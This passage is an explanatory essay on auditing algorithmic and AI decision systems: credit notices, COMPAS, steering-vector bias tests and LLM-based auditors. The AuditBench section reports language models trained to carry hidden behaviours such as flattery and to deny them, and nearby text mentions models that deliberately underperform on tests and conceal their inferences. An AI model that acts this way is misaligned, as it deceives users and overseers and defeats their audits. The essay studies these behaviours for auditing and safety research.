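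A misleading attribution can do the same damage. If the lender in the first section based its notices on conditional Shapley values, it could tell an applicant that their district counted against them, even though the model does not use it. Someone whose record wrongly shows a missed payment might dispute the address, or even move, and be refused again. The notice would also break the US rule, because the district was never part of the score. The applicant could not discover this without querying the model or seeing its formula, and the notice does not give them the right to do either.

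In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, a phone company refused a customer a contract for lack of creditworthiness, but the information that Dun & Bradstreet first gave the customer indicated good creditworthiness. A customer who relied on that information would have had nothing to correct.

A person who finds an error in the data behind a score may still be unable to show that it affected the result. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed a mistake on his form only after the denial. He could show that the entry was wrong but not that it had changed his score, because that required recalculating the score with the right answer. In Wisconsin, where a defendant named Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in sentencing, the courts require reports that contain a score to warn that COMPAS's maker, Northpointe,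 treats the calculation as proprietary. The warning is meant to make judges careful, but it gives a defendant in Rodríguez's position no way to test the mistake. Northpointe could have tested it by recalculating the score with the corrected answer, without revealing the formula.

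## Comparisons of audits with and without access to the model's internals

An auditor with the COMPAS formula could have checked whether the mistake on Glenn Rodríguez's form changed his score. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need this kind of white-box access and outside-the-box access. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, disputed this in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog, mathbabe. The two sides disagree more about what an audit is for than about what queries can reveal.

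### The purpose of an audit

Casper and colleagues list five limits of black-box audits. Nobody can try every input, so auditors must guess which ones matter. Auditors who can only query a system can't test the model separately from the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. Explanations derived from queries are often unreliable, and a failed test gives developers little help in fixing the fault.

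O'Neil answers each point. She uses all the historical data she can get from companies, sometimes because a regulator insists on it, so she can see how a system treated actual people without guessing at inputs. She accepts that a black-box audit can't locate or repair a fault, but considers that the engineers' job. In her view, an auditor only has to decide whether something is going wrong, and one who also did repairs would have a reason to find problems. Biased reasoning doesn't concern her as long as the system consistently passes a well-designed set of discrimination tests. She calls explanations "almost always nonsense", a harsher judgment than her opponents', and recommends testing for harm instead.

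Casper and colleagues want better explanations from inside the model, while O'Neil thinks an audit can do without explanations, so neither side would let an auditor rely on a black-box explanation. Some of Casper's colleagues work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, which argues that good behaviour is more reassuring when an auditor also understands what produced it. The practical argument is that a test covers only the cases in it. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against flattery than any number of sample conversations.

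O'Neil's method also needs more than black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, since an auditor who can only send queries has no records of real decisions. Both sides ask for information that companies usually keep private. Each kind was useful in the case of the health-care score that O'Neil cites, where patients' records revealed the harm and knowing what the developer had trained the model to predict pointed to a remedy.

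Records of past decisions can also fail to show which rule a model follows. Four different rules fit the lender's records in the first section, and an auditor could tell them apart only by testing invented applications. Whether a gap is lawful can depend on its cause, so an auditor who reports only the gap doesn't settle whether it is lawful.

Much of Casper and colleagues' technical evidence concerns rare failures, such as those caused by inputs designed to make a system misbehave. Gradients make the search for such inputs far more efficient. But a failure that occurs once in a million cases hardly affects the difference between two groups' approval rates, so this evidence supports white-box access more strongly for safety testing than for bias audits. Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating unearned trust in a system. Developers can make explanations misleading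 on purpose, which is another reason to test the decisions themselves.

Companies object that giving auditors wider access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or letting them work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as nuclear inspectors visit plants. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality rules and legal limits on conflicts of interest.

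### Changing race or sex inside a model

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) develops a concrete method for white-box bias audits, something Casper and colleagues did not provide, and compares it with swap tests on four simulated decisions.

| Task | Input | Output measured | What the swap test changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | Something the defendant said, as the only evidence | Rate of convictions, and of death sentences | The dialect |
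| Credit scoring | 1,000 loan applicants' profiles from Germany | Probability of a "bad" credit rating | The stated gender |
| University admissions | Grades, activities, recommendation letters and first name | Probability of admission | The first name |
| Medical diagnosis | Exam questions about a patient | Probability of the correct answer | The stated gender or ethnicity |

They tested small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, as well as versions adapted to law, finance and medicine.

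A language model's activations are long lists of numbers, and some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. Moving the activations along that direction, which researchers call steering, changes how strongly the model represents the concept without changing the prompt.

1. Run the model on texts that lean towards one end of the concept or the other. For gender, Cyberey and colleagues used sentences generated by ChatGPT that reflect common stereotypes. For race, they used texts in African American English and in the English more common among white Americans.
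2. Score each text by how much more probable the model considers one end than the other, such as female rather than male.
3. Subtract the average activations for neutral texts and combine the rest, giving more weight to texts with stronger scores. The result is the steering vector. Calculate one for each layer and keep the best.
4. Take a test input, such as a loan application, and remove any explicit mention of the concept. Cancel whatever the input still contributes along the vector, then add a chosen amount of it.
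5. Repeat this for eleven amounts between −1 and 1, and record the output each time.

If $h$ is the original list of activations, the steered list is

$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat{v} + \lambda v.$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, $\hat{v}$ is the same direction with length 1, $\rho$ is the input's position along that direction relative to neutral text, and $\lambda$ is the chosen amount. For gender, −1 is the masculine end and 1 is the feminine end. For race, −1 is white and 1 is black. The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the outputs against $\lambda$. If the concept doesn't affect the model's outputs, the slope should be close to zero.

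On admissions and medical questions, both methods found gaps below one percentage point for most models. Cyberey and colleagues included these tasks to show that steering doesn't find bias in every task. Their results differed on the other two tasks. In credit scoring, changing the stated gender moved Llama's predictions by 0.7 points, while steering gave a score of 5.1, with men more likely to be rated a bad risk. In the trials, the legal model Saul-7B convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often, and its steering score was 19.7.

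The slopes cannot be compared directly with the effect of stating the applicant's gender, because a slope is the change per unit of $\lambda$ and the masculine and feminine ends are two units apart. Llama's slope implies a difference of about 10 points between the two ends. Stating the gender had about a fifteenth of that effect. Either the words "male" and "female" move the model's internal signal much less than steering does, or something else in the model offsets their effect.

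#### The test with gendered names

Cyberey and colleagues tested whether real text could produce the bias that steering had suggested. They took first names from US birth records, calculated the share of people with each name who were female, and added the names to the credit applications without stating a gender. In all four models, names with a higher female share lay further towards the feminine end of the steering vector, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.82. The table shows the difference in "bad" ratings in percentage points, where negative numbers mean that women received fewer "bad" ratings.

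| Model | Gender stated | Names at least 90% one sex | Names at the extremes | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −1.26 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −1.02 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −1.03 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −0.44 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

For three of the models, names at the extremes revealed a larger gap than stating the gender did. For Fin-Llama3, these names also reversed the direction of the gap, which matched the steering result. This is good evidence that steering detected a real dependence that the original swap test missed. Qwen is an exception, since the simplest test found a gap at least as large as any other method.

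The larger gaps depended heavily on which names were included. When Cyberey and colleagues used every name that was at least 90 per cent male or female, Llama's gap shrank from 4.3 points to 1.3. Using only names at the extremes may exclude many common ones, because a few boys will have been given even a very feminine name. The smaller figure is probably closer to what ordinary applicants would experience.

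Comparing names was also a swap test, so anyone with black-box access could have found the same gap. Steering led the researchers to look for better inputs, and those inputs provided the evidence of unequal treatment.

#### The conflicting results on race

No comparable test supports the results for the trials. Cyberey and colleagues repeated the swap test by stating that the speaker was black or white. They also calculated another steering vector from texts people wrote from the perspective of their own or a different racial identity. The table shows the effect on convictions, where positive numbers mean more convictions for black defendants.

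| Model | Swap of dialect | Swap of stated race | Steering, vector from dialects | Steering, vector from identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that the two steering vectors give the same direction of effect, while the two swap tests can differ widely. For Llama, the steering scores were 3.2 and 2.7, but the swaps gave −1.4 and −14.4. Both steering vectors indicate a bias against black defendants, but only one of the eight swap results does. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted black defendants less often. An auditor who reported only the steering scores would have called Llama slightly biased against black defendants, although stating that a defendant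 was black lowered the conviction rate by 14 points.

Consistency between the vectors is weak evidence that they measure race, because they may share unwanted content. A vector built from tweets and their standard English translations could also encode informality or spelling, and one built from people's attempts to write as someone of another race could encode stereotypes. The gender vector comes from sentences that Cyberey and colleagues chose partly for their stereotyped traits. If a model is more likely to approve loans for people it represents as careful, and the feminine sentences describe careful people, steering will show an effect of "gender" even if sex itself has none. The researchers regard the wider coverage as an advantage, because real discrimination can also work through such associations, but it means that the score doesn't isolate sex.

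Cyberey and colleagues tested whether steering disturbed the rest of the credit decision. They calculated how much of the variation in the output each of the other facts explained, such as credit history or length of employment. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for stating the gender and 0.07 for adding names, so it left the relative weight of the other facts almost unchanged. This doesn't establish that the vector contains only gender, because a vector that meant "trustworthy" could lower every applicant's predicted risk by the same amount without changing any of the shares.

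Steering can also put the model into a state that no real application would produce, much as marginal Shapley values depend on applicants who don't exist. Suppose that stating an applicant's sex has two effects: a signal for "male" raises the predicted risk by 5 points, and a caution learned in safety training removes 4 of them. Steering changes only the signal, so the measured gap is 5 points, but real applications that state the applicant's sex differ by 1. If a name triggers the signal without the caution, the gap returns to 5. This would roughly produce the numbers for Llama in credit scoring, though nobody has shown that it is the explanation. Auditors could test whether the steering score predicts the treatment of real applicants by measuring how far apart the male and female versions of each application lie along the vector, multiplying that distance by the slope, and comparing the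 result with the observed gap.

Steering found some effects but missed others. In the admissions task, stating the applicant's race changed Qwen's probability of admission by 3.2 points in favour of black applicants, while its two steering scores were 0.9 and 0.1. Ministral favoured black applicants by 2.0 points when the prompt stated race, but both steering scores pointed slightly the other way. A sensitivity score, whether low or high, therefore doesn't establish whether a model treats applicants equally. Cyberey and colleagues note that their method assumes a concept lies along a single straight direction, which isn't true of every concept, and that it doesn't identify which words in an application cause the effect.

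### The same auditor with different access

A direct way to measure the value of access to a model's internals is to have one auditor examine the same models with and without it. Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Computation, not weight access*, using GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, as the auditor. They trained small neural networks to predict deaths among patients with a brain haemorrhage. The patients were simulated, so Liu and Yang knew every relationship in the data.

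Liu and Yang biased one network's training labels by removing many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4 per cent of the patients. Real records might have the same bias if families took dying relatives home. The network's predicted odds of death for this group were about a fifth of those from an unbiased network. Astra had to find groups whose predicted risk didn't fit their other characteristics. In some runs it had only the weights, printed in the prompt. In others it had a tool that could run calculations, and the tool either contained the weights or only returned the network's predictions.

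| Access | Found the group in the biased network | False alarm on the unbiased network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, no calculation tool | 2 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 |
| Calculation tool with the weights | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Calculation tool with predictions only | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With the tool, Astra identified the group almost perfectly whether or not it could see the weights. Without the tool, it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. Three runs per row are too few to rank the methods, but a larger set of tests gave similar results. Liu and Yang planted thresholds and interactions in networks of up to 38,401 weights. With the tool, Astra recovered them in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without them. The runs limited to predictions were as accurate as the others.

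These networks were tiny compared with a language model and had at most 20 inputs. Liu and Yang also cite a study of radiotherapy-planning networks by Nusrat and Nusrat in which a black-box auditor did worse than one that read the weights. The black-box auditor had no tools and a limited number of requests, and Liu and Yang suggest that the amount of querying and calculation allowed decides which auditor does better.

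An auditor could not tell from the weights or the predictions that the records were at fault. A network trained on accurate records would behave the same way if women farmers over 65 really did die less often. To tell these cases apart, the auditor would have to know how the hospitals recorded deaths, which requires outside-the-box access.

Repairing the network was the one task that required the weights. Astra's best attempts removed most of the bias but also changed other patients' predictions, and a simple script did slightly better. This fits O'Neil's division of labour, in which the auditor finds the harm and the engineers, who already have the weights, correct it.

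#### A blinded audit with queries alone

Liu and Yang (2026) ran a harder test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, using data from 19,435 stroke patients. They trained eight models, made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an abrupt jump in risk, such as at a certain age. Astra audited all 32 models three times through queries, without knowing which had planted flaws.

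It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but smaller than the threshold Liu and Yang set in advance. About 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find in the model. Each report is a specific statement about the model's output, so a program can test it with more queries, and Liu and Yang recommend doing this before a person reads the list.

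The flaws were large and were of three kinds named in the prompt, so the result doesn't show how well Astra would find an unfamiliar kind of flaw. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for those three kinds found all 24.

They also asked Astra for surprising relationships in the eight unaltered models and tested these on patients who had joined the trial later. Of the 601 relationships tested, only 11 per cent held up, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of features. Astra described the models accurately, with a formula that accounted for nearly 98 per cent of the variation in their outputs on average, but much of what the models had learned was noise.

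#### Language models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of access for auditing language models. They trained 56 models, each to behave in one of 14 unwanted ways, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An auditing agent, itself a language model, could chat with each model and use an extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour.

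The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used another language model to write many varied prompts. The best of them had the audited model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents about the behaviour and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. With the stronger training, white-box tools did worse on average than chat alone.

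One white-box tool, which steered the models towards honesty using the same general technique as Cyberey and colleagues, reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false admissions. This is direct evidence that steering can produce behaviour from which an auditor learns nothing about the unsteered model.

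One of the 14 behaviours was unequal treatment, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. None was racial or sexual bias. The agent rarely discovered the unequal treatment by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. With a tool that had the model write the user's next message, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The agent had learned from the tool which feature to swap, information that an auditor with only a swap test lacks.

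Black-box access isn't always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it was not sufficient to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and another in which comparing a model's activations before and after extra training revealed the subject of that training better than prompting did. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives an example closer to a bias audit. A model trained to conceal the user's gender replied that it had no information about it, while tools that read its activations found strong signals of "female". An auditor who relied on that reply would have been wrong about what the model had inferred. The activations alone don't show whether the inference affects the model's advice, but a swap test could.

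### The reliability of interpretability tools

The argument for looking inside models also depends on how well researchers can interpret what they find there. Casper and colleagues hoped that understanding a model's computations would help auditors show that a fault is absent, but two leading teams have since moved away from trying to understand models completely. In a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

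Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's activations into text have improved a good deal, and the company uses them in monitors for its deployed models. But Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A regulator would have even more reason for caution, because the developer's researchers know the model better and can check a tool's output against the model's training.

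Lindsey also says these tools are worth continuing to improve because monitors that only read text may catch fewer problems as models write down less of their reasoning. A swap test is less affected because it compares decisions rather than reasoning, although a model that recognises the test may still behave differently.

### Models that people can read

An organisation can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a model that needs no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin, one of the critics of ProPublica's analysis, made this case in her 2019 article "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable ...". She argues that an explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the reader usually can't tell which. She also denies that interpretable models have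 to be less accurate.

The stroke models provide a small test of that last claim. Liu and Yang measured how often each model predicted a higher risk for a patient who later died than for one who survived.

| Model | Correct ranking, per cent | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79.4 | Yes, as a formula |
| Explainable boosting machine | 79.4 | Yes, as a set of charts |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 79.2 | No |
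| Neural network | 78.9 | No |

The readable models were at least as accurate as the others, including when they predicted death or dependency. These data contain 25 clinical facts per patient, a format that suits simple models, so the result provides little evidence about models that use images or free text.

Reading the formula would also have exposed the one flaw that Astra missed in all three runs. Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visual-spatial disorder in a logistic regression, so that the symptom lowered the risk of death when it should have raised it. The effect was modest, but the formula would have had a visible minus sign in front of the symptom.

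A readable model can still be unsound. Astra reported more problems per run in the explainable boosting machines than in any other kind of model, mostly small steps in their curves. One of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study accepted the planted spike at age 38 in a similar chart. The dispute over COMPAS also showed that a readable formula doesn't help people who can't see it.

A company that screens résumés with a language model could use the model only to extract a few facts, such as qualifications and years of experience, and then score those facts with a published formula. Auditors would still have to test whether the extraction depends on the applicant's name, but they could check the scoring by arithmetic. If the formula rejected everyone with a career break, any applicant could see the rule.
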